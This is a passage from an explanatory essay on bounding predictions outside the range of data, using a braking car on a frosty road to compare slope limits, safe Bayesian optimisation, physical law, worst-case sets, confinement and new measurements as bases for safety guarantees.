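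But records often fit several formulas. Suppose the car stopped in 6.4 m from 10 m/s, in 14.3 m from 15 m/s and in 25.5 m from 20 m/s. A straight line fits these points to within about 1 m, less than ordinary scatter. At 30 m/s, the line predicts 44 m and the braking formula predicts 57 m. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, by Pfister and Bühlmann, gives a similar example with two artificial datasets. A straight line fitted both equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but its predictions outside the data were good only for the first dataset, which was linear.

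Periodicity is another strong premise. If road friction repeats every year, one complete year of records determines it for all later years, but a summer of records isn't enough because it covers only part of the period.

### A limit on the slope

Engineers who don't know the formula may still be willing to say how fast the function can change. A function *f* has Lipschitz constant *L* if it changes by at most *L* per unit of input:

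$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply this idea to the error of a learned model *g*. If the difference *f* − *g* has Lipschitz constant *L*, then the error at a new input *x* is at most the error at any recorded input *x*₀ plus *L* times the distance between them:

$$\lVert f(x)-g(x)\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f(x_0)-g(x_0)\rVert+L\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert .$$

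If the network's error is 0.5 m at 5 °C and *L* is 0.1 m per °C, the error at −5 °C is at most 1.5 m. The bound grows steadily with distance and needs no probabilities.

A single constant *L* has to cover the steepest slope anywhere between the data and the query. In the ice world, the stopping distance rises by 279 m as the temperature falls from 5 to −5 °C, so *L* must be at least 27.9 m per °C. With that constant, the bound is already ±28 m at 4 °C, where the road is no different from those in the records.

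### Derivatives no more extreme than in the data

Pfister and Bühlmann take the limits on slope from the data and assume that they hold everywhere. In the simplest version, the slope of *f* in any direction, at any input, must lie between the lowest and highest slopes that *f* has in that direction on the support *D*.

To bound *f* at a distant input *x*, start from some *x*₀ in *D* and move in a straight line to *x*. Along the way, *f* can rise by at most the highest slope times the distance. This is true for every starting point, so one can keep whichever gives the tightest limit. Writing *D_v f* for the slope in the direction *v* from *x*₀ to *x*, the bounds are

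$$B_{\text{up}}(x)=\inf_{x_0\in D}\Big(f(x_0)+\sup_{z\in D}D_vf(z)\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert\Big),$$

$$B_{\text{lo}}(x)=\sup_{x_0\in D}\Big(f(x_0)+\inf_{z\in D}D_vf(z)\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert\Big).$$

On the support, both bounds equal *f* if its slopes there are bounded, so the method changes nothing where there are plenty of data. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every function that agrees with *f* on *D* and respects the limits lies between the bounds. They also prove a partial converse, that on a closed and bounded domain some functions that respect the limits come arbitrarily close to either bound. Predicting the midpoint between the bounds minimizes the worst-case squared error.

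The same kind of assumption can be made about any higher derivative. For order *q*, one extends *f* from *x*₀ with a Taylor polynomial and assumes only that the *q*-th derivative stays within its observed range. The choice of order matters, as the braking formula shows with records from 10 to 20 m/s and a query at 30 m/s. The slope within the records never exceeds 2.55 m per m/s, so the first-order bounds are 38 m and 51 m. The true distance is 57 m. The first-order assumption fails because the slope keeps increasing with speed, even though the car behaves no differently above 20 m/s. The second derivative of the formula is constant, so the second-order bounds both equal 57 m.

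In practice the engineers must estimate *f* and its derivatives from noisy records, and derivatives are hard to estimate. Pfister and Bühlmann use a random forest, which averages many decision trees, combined with local polynomial fits. They prove that the estimated bounds converge to the true ones if the estimates of *f* and its derivatives converge everywhere on the support and the sample gradually fills it. Intervals built from these bounds then reach their claimed coverage at each input, including inputs off the support, as the sample grows. A safety proof needs this kind of validity, but the result holds only in the limit and only under the derivative assumption.

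The simulations used piecewise linear functions with part of the input range removed, and the slopes were drawn so that the assumption held. The error in the estimated bounds shrank as the sample size grew from 100 to 1,600 for random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. It did not shrink for linear regression, which can't represent such functions. Outside the support, the four methods' own predictions differed, but they became very similar when each method used the midpoint between its bounds instead.

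The gap between the bounds also measures extrapolation better than distance does. In Pfister and Bühlmann's experiment, half of the test points were outside the support. When they ranked the points by distance to the nearest observation, the error rose sharply after the first half. When they ranked them by the gap, the error rose only after about three quarters, because the gap is small at distant points where the function is still well determined. For example, if *f* doesn't depend on some input, the gap stays at zero when only that input changes.

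They then tested 80% prediction intervals on two real datasets. One gives the crown area of trees and the dry mass of their foliage, and the other gives the size, weight and age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. They sorted each dataset by crown area or shell length, split it into eight parts, and predicted each part from the other seven. Standard intervals, including conformal ones, contained too few of the true values on some parts. The intervals based on the extrapolation bounds kept their coverage but were somewhat too wide.

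Pfister and Bühlmann take this as encouraging evidence for an assumption they call uncheckable. They had the outcomes for every part of the data they left out, so it is good evidence about trees and abalone. The braking engineers could run the same test by hiding all stops between 5 and 10 °C and predicting them from the warmer ones. The method would pass this test even in the ice world.

Suppose the summer records never show a slope steeper than 0.1 m per °C in either direction. The coldest stop was at 5 °C and took 40 m, so the first-order bounds at −5 °C, ten degrees away, are 40 ± 1 m. Anyone who accepts the derivative assumption must accept these bounds, which are correct in the grip world but wrong by 278 m in the ice world.

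The bound also depends on how the engineers record the input. If they record whether there is frost instead of the temperature, the framework gives no bound, because Pfister and Bühlmann allow categorical inputs only when those inputs require no extrapolation. The narrow interval comes from treating the drop from 5 to −5 °C like any other ten-degree drop.

### Exploring a machine without breaking it

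Control engineers use these premises to decide what a machine may safely do next. Knuth and colleagues define a trusted region as all states and controls within a chosen distance of selected training points, and compute one error limit ε for the whole region. In one of their illustrations, *L* is 0.19, no point in the region is more than 0.36 from a training point, and the largest training error is 0.12, so ε ≈ 0.19. Their planner steers only to points at least ε inside the boundary, so the model's error can't carry the robot out of the region. They tested the planner with learned models of a quadrotor and a robot arm. A planner that used the same models without the error limit could drift from its plan and become unsafe.

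This approach works because the robot stays near its data. Knuth and colleagues note that *L* may be larger outside the region where they estimated it.

A second group of methods explores step by step. For example, an engineer may be tuning a controller on a real machine and must never try a setting whose performance falls below a safety threshold. The SafeOpt algorithm starts from settings known to be safe, fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, and adds a setting only if a lower confidence bound and a Lipschitz constant together imply that it is safe. The confidence interval is μ(*x*) ± βσ(*x*), where μ and σ are the Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation. For the interval to hold with the stated probability, β must include an upper limit *B* on the norm of the unknown function. The norm is a number that grows as the function gets larger or oscillates faster, as measured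 by the kernel.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues criticise this premise in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the proper β with a convenient constant such as 2 or 3, which voids the safety guarantee. Using the proper β restores the guarantee, but only for someone who knows *B*. They review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that would let an engineer turn ordinary knowledge about a machine into a value for *B*. For some kernels, for instance, the norm is a kind of energy that penalises high frequencies, which helps intuition but isn't enough to decide whether *B* should be 5 or 50.

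They measured what a wrong *B* does on 100 artificial functions whose true norm was 10, with 10,000 runs on each:

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| SafeOpt with *B* = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| SafeOpt with *B* = 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| SafeOpt with *B* = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
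| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

The target was a failure probability of at most 1%. With *B* = 2.5, the failure rate averaged over functions meets this target, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and an engineer has only one machine. Overestimating *B* to be cautious doesn't solve the problem either, because in most runs the method then allows no new settings.

The last row is Fiedler and colleagues' own alternative, which leaves the norm out of the safety check. It needs a Lipschitz constant *L* and a limit *E* on the measurement noise. After measuring *y* at setting *x*₀, it accepts a new setting *x* if

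$$y-E-L\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert\ge h,$$

where *h* is the safety threshold. The true value at *x*₀ is at least *y* − *E*, and it can fall by at most *L* times the distance on the way to *x*, so *x* is safe. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, but a bad choice costs only time.

The zeros in that row show how the method behaves when *L* is right. Fiedler and colleagues computed *L* from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. They acknowledge that the method depends on a correct *L* and argue that a limit on slope at least has a meaning engineers can discuss.

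The braking example shows what happens when *L* is wrong. Suppose the engineers test at successively lower temperatures, the car must stop within 45 m, and the noise is at most 2 m. At 5 °C the car stops in 40 m. With *L* = 1 m per °C, ten times the steepest slope on record, the rule allows a test 3 °C colder, at 2 °C. The car again stops in 40 m, so the rule allows a test at −1 °C. If the road has frozen, the car needs 319 m to stop. Taking small steps doesn't prevent this, because the last step relies on a false value of *L*.

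### Why data cannot supply the constant

The records alone can't provide the upper bound on *L* that safety requires. Without noise, the slope between any two observations can't exceed *L*, so the steepest one is only a lower bound. The records may miss a steep place even within their own range. If a bump in the curve occupies a thousandth of the temperature range, 1,000 randomly placed stops will all miss it with a probability of about 37%. Noise causes the opposite error, an overestimate, since two stops at 20.00 and 20.01 °C that differ by 2 m of ordinary scatter give a slope of 200 m per °C.

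Knuth and colleagues try to correct for missed steep places with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They record the steepest slope among many sampled pairs of inputs, repeat this several times, and fit the distribution that such maxima approach when they have a finite upper limit. Their value for *L* is the estimated limit plus a margin, and it exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability ρ. The method needs three such constants, so the overall guarantee holds with probability ρ³, or about 86% for ρ = 95%. This probability is correct only in the limit of infinitely many pairs, and only for the region they sampled. Fiedler and colleagues reject such estimates for machines that must never fail, because collecting the samples means trying settings before anyone knows they are safe.

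Estimating the norm has the same difficulty. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) reports an earlier finding that the norm of a function fitted to data underestimates the norm of the true function. It therefore deliberately overestimates the norm from the data and proves that exploration using this estimate is safe with high probability. But observationally equivalent worlds can have different true norms, so the proof also needs an assumption about which functions are plausible.

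The obstacle isn't confined to inputs off the support. Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, asked whether an interval can become narrower when the true curve happens to be smooth and still be valid when it is rough. For the usual classes of smooth functions, the answer is no. His central inequality says that an interval with coverage 1 − α has an average length of at least

$$\left(1-\alpha-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)\omega(\varepsilon)$$

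for any ε > 0. Here ω(ε) is the largest difference in the quantity of interest between the true world and any other possible world whose data distribution lies within ε of the true one. The inequality requires that the possible worlds include all mixtures between any two of them.

The two-world argument is the special case in which the point of interest lies outside the support of the data. If every stopping distance from 40 to 319 m is possible at −5 °C, two worlds can differ by 279 m at that temperature and still have the same data distribution. A 90% interval must then be at least 0.9 × 279 ≈ 251 m long on average, however many summer stops are recorded.

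On the support, ω shrinks as data accumulate, but only as fast as the roughest permitted curve allows. Suppose the engineers know only that the slope is at most 1, in suitable units. A bump of width *w* can then be about *w* high, and about *nw* of the *n* observations fall on it. Noise hides the bump as long as *w*² × *nw* is below about 1, so bumps up to a height of roughly *n*^(−1/3) can go unnoticed. With a million observations, that height is 0.01. If the engineers knew that the curve was extremely smooth, an interval about a tenth as long would be enough. Even if the curve is that smooth, they can't use the shorter interval unless they know this from a source other than the data.

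Predictions don't have the same problem, since some estimators automatically become more accurate when the curve is smooth. Low remarks that even then, it may not be possible to tell from the data how accurate a particular estimate is. Genovese and Wasserman extend the result to bands that must contain a whole curve, and respond by asking for a slightly weaker kind of coverage. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands*, keep the usual coverage and add a condition that makes rough curves distinguishable from smooth ones. They prove that this condition, which is again an assumption about the curve, is necessary and sufficient for adaptive bands to exist.

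### What shape can do

Low mentions one exception. If the curve is known to be monotone, meaning that it never falls or never rises, intervals can adapt, within limits, to an unknown degree of roughness and stay valid. A monotone curve cannot rise and then fall between two measurements. If the car needs 23 m to stop from 19 m/s and 28 m from 21 m/s, its stopping distance from 20 m/s must lie between 23 m and 28 m.

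Outside the support of the data, monotonicity gives a bound on one side only. If stopping distance rises with speed, a stop from 15 m/s that took 15 m shows that the car needs no more than 15 m from 13 m/s under the same conditions, but it puts no upper limit on the distance from 25 m/s. Engineers can use this by testing the worst case first. The direction of an effect is also usually easier to defend than a number for its size, but an assumed direction can be wrong. Ice near its melting point usually offers less grip than much colder ice, so an icy road can become less slippery as it gets colder.

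### Defending a limit on slope

An engineer can sometimes justify a constant without estimating it from the same records. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest physical knowledge or detailed simulation as sources in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, and leave practitioners to judge each case. A simulation helps only if it includes whatever could make the function steep. One that omits the freezing of water would give a precise estimate of 0.1 m per °C but miss any steeper change that freezing causes.

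Working backwards from what the safety case needs often helps. If the car has 60 m of clear road at −5 °C, the safety case holds for any average slope up to 2 m per °C, twenty times the steepest recorded slope of 0.1. The engineers can then ask whether anything between 5 and −5 °C could produce a slope above 2, instead of having to defend a limit of 0.1. On a road that stays dry, the main possible causes are changes in the tyres and brakes, which the engineers can look up or test separately, so a limit of 2 may be easy to defend. On a wet road, ice is an obvious possible cause. The same limit can therefore be reasonable for a dry road and indefensible for a wet one at the same temperature, so the car needs a way to detect which it is on.

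## Assumptions about the world: physical law, worst-case sets, confinement and new measurements

Limits on slope or shape are assumptions about the curve that relates temperature to stopping distance. Engineers can also make assumptions about the road, the car and the people around it. They can derive a bound from physics, prove that the car is safe for every behaviour in some set, keep it off frosty roads, or brake on a frosty road and measure the stopping distance.

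### A bound from mechanics

On a level road, friction decelerates a braking car at μ*g*, where μ is the friction coefficient, whatever the car weighs. From 25 m/s, the car stops in about 32 m if μ is 1 and about 637 m if μ is 0.05. If μ stays between these values, the stopping distance stays between about 32 m and 637 m, even if the friction changes along the way. This interval contains both the 40 m of the grip world and the 319 m of the ice world.

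An interval 605 m wide is still enough to choose a speed. A car that has to stop within 100 m can drive at 9.9 m/s (about 36 km/h) even if μ is 0.05.

The evidence for this bound comes from outside the summer stops. People have tested the laws of motion on far more than cars, and engineers can take the lower limit on friction from tyre tests on wet ice. But the bound also assumes a level road. On a road that drops 5 m in every 100 m, gravity pulls the car forward as strongly as friction with μ = 0.05 holds it back, so the car never stops and the bound is wrong, even though the laws of motion still hold.

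### Sound abstraction

No verifier can follow every molecule in a tyre, so the strictest type of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues describe is a coarser model that is a sound abstraction of physical law. Each detailed state of the world corresponds to one or more states of the coarse model, and whenever the world can move from one state to another, the coarse model must allow a corresponding move.

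For example, a coarse model of braking might record only the speed, once every 0.1 s. From 25 m/s, it allows any next speed from 24.0 to 24.96 m/s, which covers every friction coefficient μ between 0.05 and 1. A model that allows only 24.2 m/s is more precise but unsound, because the real speed on ice would be 24.9 m/s.

If the coarse model is sound at every step, each real journey matches at least one journey in the model. A proof that no journey in the model ends in a collision then covers the real ones too, and no error probability accumulates from step to step. The ranges grow instead, and after one second of braking the model allows any speed from about 15 to 24.5 m/s.

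Dalrymple and colleagues argue that today's physical theories are completely accurate in certain domains, since effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to current AI systems. The safety specification would have to require the system to stay within those domains. They expect the main difficulty to be the immense computation required, which they hope to reduce by building models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

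Even a perfect theory doesn't describe the starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a molecule's toxicity, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Physics can predict that a wet road will freeze, but not that a lorry spilled diesel on the next bend an hour ago. People are even harder to predict, because a pedestrian's next step depends on a brain state that no car sensor can measure.

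### A machine that loses work to friction

Most physical models that engineers use are simplifications. The difference between such a model's output and reality is called model discrepancy. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied its effects with a "simple machine" that turns effort *x* into work. The ideal law is *y* = β*x*, where β is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces

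$$\zeta(x)=\frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}.$$

The true efficiency is 0.65, the slope at very low effort.

The talk slides *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) first fit the ideal law as if it were exact. With 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of β was 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91, it was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, and with unlimited data it would be exactly 0.565. More data therefore make the analyst more certain of a wrong value. The wrong value also depends on where the observations are, since efforts between 2 and 6 would give 0.529.

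The error grows outside the data. With β = 0.565, the ideal law predicts 3.39 units of work at effort 6, while the machine produces 3.00. At effort 20, the law predicts 11.3 and the machine produces 6.5.

The usual remedy adds an unknown discrepancy function δ(*x*) to the ideal law and gives δ a Gaussian process prior. More data then improve predictions at effort 1.5 but not at effort 6, because all the data lie between 0 and 4. The intervals at effort 6 are wide, but O'Hagan warns that they may still be too narrow. As in the grip and ice worlds, the cause is that for any value of β, some δ makes the sum of the law and δ match reality perfectly wherever there are data.

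Physical knowledge can reduce this freedom. Friction wastes almost no work at very low effort and more as effort rises, so the discrepancy δ should start at zero with zero slope and then fall. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they used realistic priors on δ.

To extrapolate, engineers need to know the efficiency and also how the friction loss grows beyond their data. O'Hagan calls the second requirement "seriously challenging". Even with the true efficiency of 0.65, the ideal law alone predicts 3.9 at effort 6, which is further from the real 3.0 than the prediction from the wrong value.

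*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) tests a weaker assumption on the same machine, fixing only the average discrepancy over a range of efforts. With unlimited data, assuming that the discrepancy averages zero over efforts from 0.2 to 4 gives an estimated efficiency of about 0.574, and assuming the same from 0.2 to 1 gives about 0.628. Only the correct average gives the true value of 0.65. The narrower range does better because the machine is nearly ideal at low effort, but an engineer would have to know that from physics.

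Li and Xiong (2026) extend this method in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*. They report accurate predictions for mirrors used in chip manufacturing at temperatures far above those in the training data, which they attribute to better estimates of the physical parameters. But their proof that the data determine the parameters still requires someone to choose values for the average discrepancies in advance. They suggest zero if nothing better is known, but zero is wrong for the simple machine.

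### Causal invariance

Causal invariance, the assumption that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, is weaker than physical law because it doesn't specify what the dependence is. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a statistical method that searches data from several environments for inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them.

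In two rainy towns, for example, stopping distances may be longer when the road is wetter and when more people carry umbrellas. In a third town, where people use umbrellas against the sun, stopping distances are related only to wetness. A model that uses wetness and ignores umbrellas should then work better in a fourth town. Each new town tests the assumption that the relation with wetness holds elsewhere, but the next town could still be different.

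Invariance doesn't determine whether the road has grip or ice, because both worlds satisfy it. Within each, temperature and moisture affect friction the same way in every town. The assumption helps to choose the right inputs, but something else has to determine their effect outside the range of the data.

### Proving safety for every case in a set

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically. A nondeterministic model lists everything that may happen next without giving probabilities, and the verifier must prove safety for each possibility. This is a form of Knightian uncertainty, which is represented by a set of possibilities without probabilities.

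Consider a pedestrian who stands 3 m from the car's path and may walk towards it at any moment, at up to 2 m/s. The pedestrian needs at least 1.5 s to reach the path. If we ignore reaction time, the car is safe against all such behaviour if it can always stop within 1.5 s, so its speed must not exceed 1.5 × μ*g*:

| Road | Speed limit if pedestrians walk (2 m/s) | Speed limit if they may run (6 m/s) |
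|---|---|---|
| Dry, μ = 0.8 | 11.8 m/s | 3.9 m/s |
| Ice, μ = 0.1 | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Lowest friction, μ = 0.05 | 0.7 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

The proof assumes that the set contains whatever the pedestrian actually does, but it doesn't require a prediction of what that will be. Engineers can support this assumption with known limits on how fast people move and observations of many pedestrians. Even thousands of observations can't prove it, because a single faster pedestrian would refute it. Making the set larger makes the assumption safer but leaves the car less freedom, and a car that allowed for runners and the lowest friction would hardly move in a city.

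A set can also contain probability distributions. Winter records from a road might show that ice forms on at most 10% of frosty nights but not establish an exact figure. The set then contains every distribution that gives ice a probability between 0 and 10%. If driving at 25 m/s causes a collision exactly when there is ice, the collision probability is at most 10%. Mathematicians call a set of distributions a credal set if it is closed and contains every mixture of its members.

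A common decision rule for such sets is to choose the action whose worst-case average outcome is best. If a crash is as bad as 1,000 slow journeys, the worst-case average for driving fast is as bad as 100 slow journeys, while driving slowly is only as bad as one, so the car slows down. But if the set includes a world where the car crashes whatever it does, every action has the same worst case and the rule can't be used to choose between them. In a philosophy thesis with applications to climate decisions, Bradley concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

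### Infra-Bayesian learning

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning with sets of this kind. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, offers it as a way to address the failure of Bayesian guarantees when the true world isn't among the learner's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are partial descriptions, such as "friction on this road is between 0.05 and 0.2 in frost", so one of them can be true even if nobody can describe the world completely.

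Updating a worst-case judgement takes some care. Suppose we don't know which of two explanations for a warning light is true: either it comes on during 90% of nights and there is never any ice, or it comes on during 10% of nights and always because of ice. Driving normally earns 5 points without ice. With ice it earns 0, because the car slides harmlessly but arrives late. Driving slowly earns 2 points either way. When the light is off, there is no ice and the car drives normally.

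Before the night begins, ignoring the light guarantees an average of at least 4.5 points, while slowing down for it guarantees only 2.3. Once the light is on, the worst case is 0 points for driving normally and 2 for driving slowly. A car that compares worst cases again at that point would slow down, abandoning the plan with the better initial guarantee.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe an update that prevents this reversal. Each explanation keeps a weight λ for the probability it gave to what happened, and an offset *b* for the value it expected from what didn't happen. It then scores an action as

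$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{points}]+b .$$

Driving normally scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5 under the first explanation and 0.1 × 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 under the second. The worst case is 4.5 again, so the plan doesn't change. This consistency preserves a guarantee about the average over nights, but the car still slides if there is ice tonight.

The theory also lets a learner mix sets using ordinary probabilities. If the world where the car always crashes gets a weight of 5%, it adds the same expected loss to every action, so it no longer affects the choice. The exact weight matters only for worlds where the action makes a difference, and for those the engineers again need a prior.

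Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applied these ideas to repeated choices. In each round, the learner picks an action, an adversary picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows for that action, and the learner observes an outcome. The learner tries to do nearly as well as the best worst-case guarantee available to someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient algorithm for a linear version. Its total shortfall after *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*, so the average per round tends to zero. They also proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists for them.

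The theorem assumes that a known class of hypotheses contains the true one. Its learner also earns reward in the same rounds in which it learns, so it never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary never produces. A car that learns in summer and drives in winter doesn't have that advantage. The simpler of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithms also tries any action for which its current knowledge allows no outcome, which would be dangerous on frosty roads.

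Practical work on infra-Bayesian agents has only begun. Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first proof of concept, for problems where each decision is separate from the next. Its worst-case losses were lower than those of ordinary reinforcement learning agents, but it doesn't cover braking, which requires a sequence of linked decisions. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how sets of distributions can replace detailed dynamics in sequential problems while keeping performance guarantees, much as a sound abstraction does.

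### Staying inside the tested conditions

A designer can avoid needing a bound at −5 °C by confining the car to places where it never brakes at that temperature, such as a heated hall. A physical limit can make mistakes less serious. For example, a governor that keeps the speed below 10 m/s limits the stopping distance on a level road to about 102 m, even with μ = 0.05. A monitor can also signal the car to return when conditions change. A thermometer suits this better than a learned detector, because engineers can test it in a cold chamber without knowing anything about braking.

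Engineers call the conditions in which a system may operate its operational design domain. It should be smaller than the domain in which they validated the system, to leave room for errors and for the time needed to stop operating. Suppose the tests covered temperatures down to 5 °C, and the engineers make three further assumptions:

- The thermometer is wrong by at most 1 °C.
- The road ahead is at most 3 °C colder than the place where the car measures.
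- The temperature falls by at most 3 °C per hour, and the car can always park within 20 minutes.

The last assumption adds 1 °C, so the car must start leaving the road when the thermometer shows 5 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 10 °C. Between 5 and 10 °C, it may drive only to reach a parking place. The records cover that range, so the engineers can test the fallback there too.

Each assumption can fail. If the car drives out of a tunnel at 12 °C into air at −2 °C, the assumed limit on cooling is far off. Roadworks may block the way to the parking place. A thermometer can't detect spilled oil on a warm day, so the engineers must know which conditions to monitor. Weather records, sensor tests and practice runs can support these assumptions, but only for disturbances somebody has thought of.

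Confinement also makes the other assumptions easier to justify. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars in known or controllable environments. But confinement limits when a system can be used. In a town with long winters, the car would be parked for months. An AI system meant to find new drugs or materials would lose much of its value if it stayed entirely within familiar conditions.

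### Labels from the new region

If the engineers want to use the car in frost, they can collect records there. If the only possibilities are grip and ice, one stop at −5 °C is enough to tell which holds, because the two stopping distances, 40 m and 319 m, differ by much more than the usual scatter of 2 m. Such stops extend the support of the data to −5 °C.

Young works out how quickly such targeted measurements help when they are noisy. If an outcome in the new region matches the hidden bit with probability 1 − ε, each measurement there multiplies an upper bound on the average epistemic uncertainty by

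$$2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

This factor is 0.6 for ε = 0.1 and about 0.98 for ε = 0.4. Bringing the bound below 0.01 nats therefore takes ten measurements when ε = 0.1 and 226 when ε = 0.4.

The choice of measurement also matters. Young shows that a measurement's value for a prediction equals the information it gives about the hidden facts, minus the information it would still give about them to someone who already knew the outcome at the query. Suppose the engineers don't know whether frost causes ice or whether the car's clock is slow. Checking the clock gives them information about the hidden facts, but it would give them just as much if they already knew the stopping distance, so its value for predicting that distance is zero.

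A measurement supports a claim about other frosty nights only if the tested night is representative of them. If each frosty night has an independent 10% chance of ice, there is a 59% chance that five test nights will all be free of ice. The engineers need 29 nights for a 95% chance of seeing ice at least once.

The engineers would learn more by flooding a test track, letting it freeze and braking on it. A few stops would let them measure the friction on ice directly. They would still have to argue that real roads are never more slippery than the track, but they would no longer depend on chance to get data on ice.

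### When the first trial may be the disaster

The engineers could test for ice more safely by braking from 2 m/s in an empty car park than by braking from 25 m/s towards a wall. From 2 m/s, the car stops in about 0.25 m if μ is 0.8, 2 m if μ is 0.1, and 4 m at the lowest friction of 0.05. They could then put the measured friction into the braking formula to calculate the stopping distance from 25 m/s.

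A physical law lets engineers learn about a dangerous condition from a harmless test, but they must also assume that friction is the same at both speeds. This is false on deep water, where a tyre that grips at 2 m/s can float at 25 m/s.

Even a small first step can be too large. In 2006, researchers in London gave six volunteers the experimental antibody TGN1412 at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had appeared safe in animals, and all six suffered multiple organ failure. The safety margin relied on animals and people reacting to the drug in similar ways.

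Sometimes no version of the test is harmless. Reinforcement learning researchers use the word "trap" for a situation from which an agent can't recover. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, and the left one is fatal in one possible world and the right one in another. Before the first press, both worlds have given the agent the same data, so it presses the left button with the same probability *p* in both. Its chance of disaster is *p* in the first world and 1 − *p* in the second, so it is at least one half in at least one of them. The agent can't improve these odds through experience, because its first useful observation comes after the choice. To do better, it needs outside knowledge about the buttons or the option to press neither.

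### Choosing between the four

For the frosty road, the four substitutes compare as follows:

| Substitute | Bound on braking from 25 m/s at −5 °C | What engineers must defend | Where it can be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | 32 to 637 m | A level road and limits on friction | Systems whose physics and starting state are known well enough |
| Worst-case set | As wide as the set | Nothing outside the set can happen | Any system, but a large set may leave no useful action |
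| Confinement | None needed while it holds | Sensors, limits on disturbances and a safe fallback | Tasks that can stop or stay in familiar conditions |
| New measurements | About 319 m after tests on ice | The tests represent later use | Conditions that engineers can create at an acceptable risk |

New measurements give the narrowest bound but can be the most dangerous to obtain. Confinement is usually the easiest to defend when the task allows it, because engineers can test most of its assumptions without entering the unfamiliar region. Physical law covers a wider range of conditions but gives a wider interval. Worst-case sets are most useful for bounding the behavior of people and other systems that nobody can predict precisely, as long as a modest set can plausibly cover that behavior.

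In practice engineers combine these assumptions. They could keep the car at or below 9.9 m/s in frost on level roads, where mechanics and the lower limit on friction guarantee that it stops within 100 m. Low-speed tests on the coldest and wettest roads could then justify a higher speed on some routes, while a thermometer and a speed governor enforce the limits. The combined guarantee holds only if every assumption is true, so doubts about them add up.

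Physical law, worst-case sets, confinement and new measurements are much harder to combine for a world model of an economy or an ecosystem. Physical law rules out very little of what a market might do, and almost no action would be acceptable under a worst-case set that included every possible human reaction. Confining an AI system to a simulated market would protect the real one, but tests there wouldn't show how people respond to the system. A trial in the real market would show this, but it might permanently change that market.
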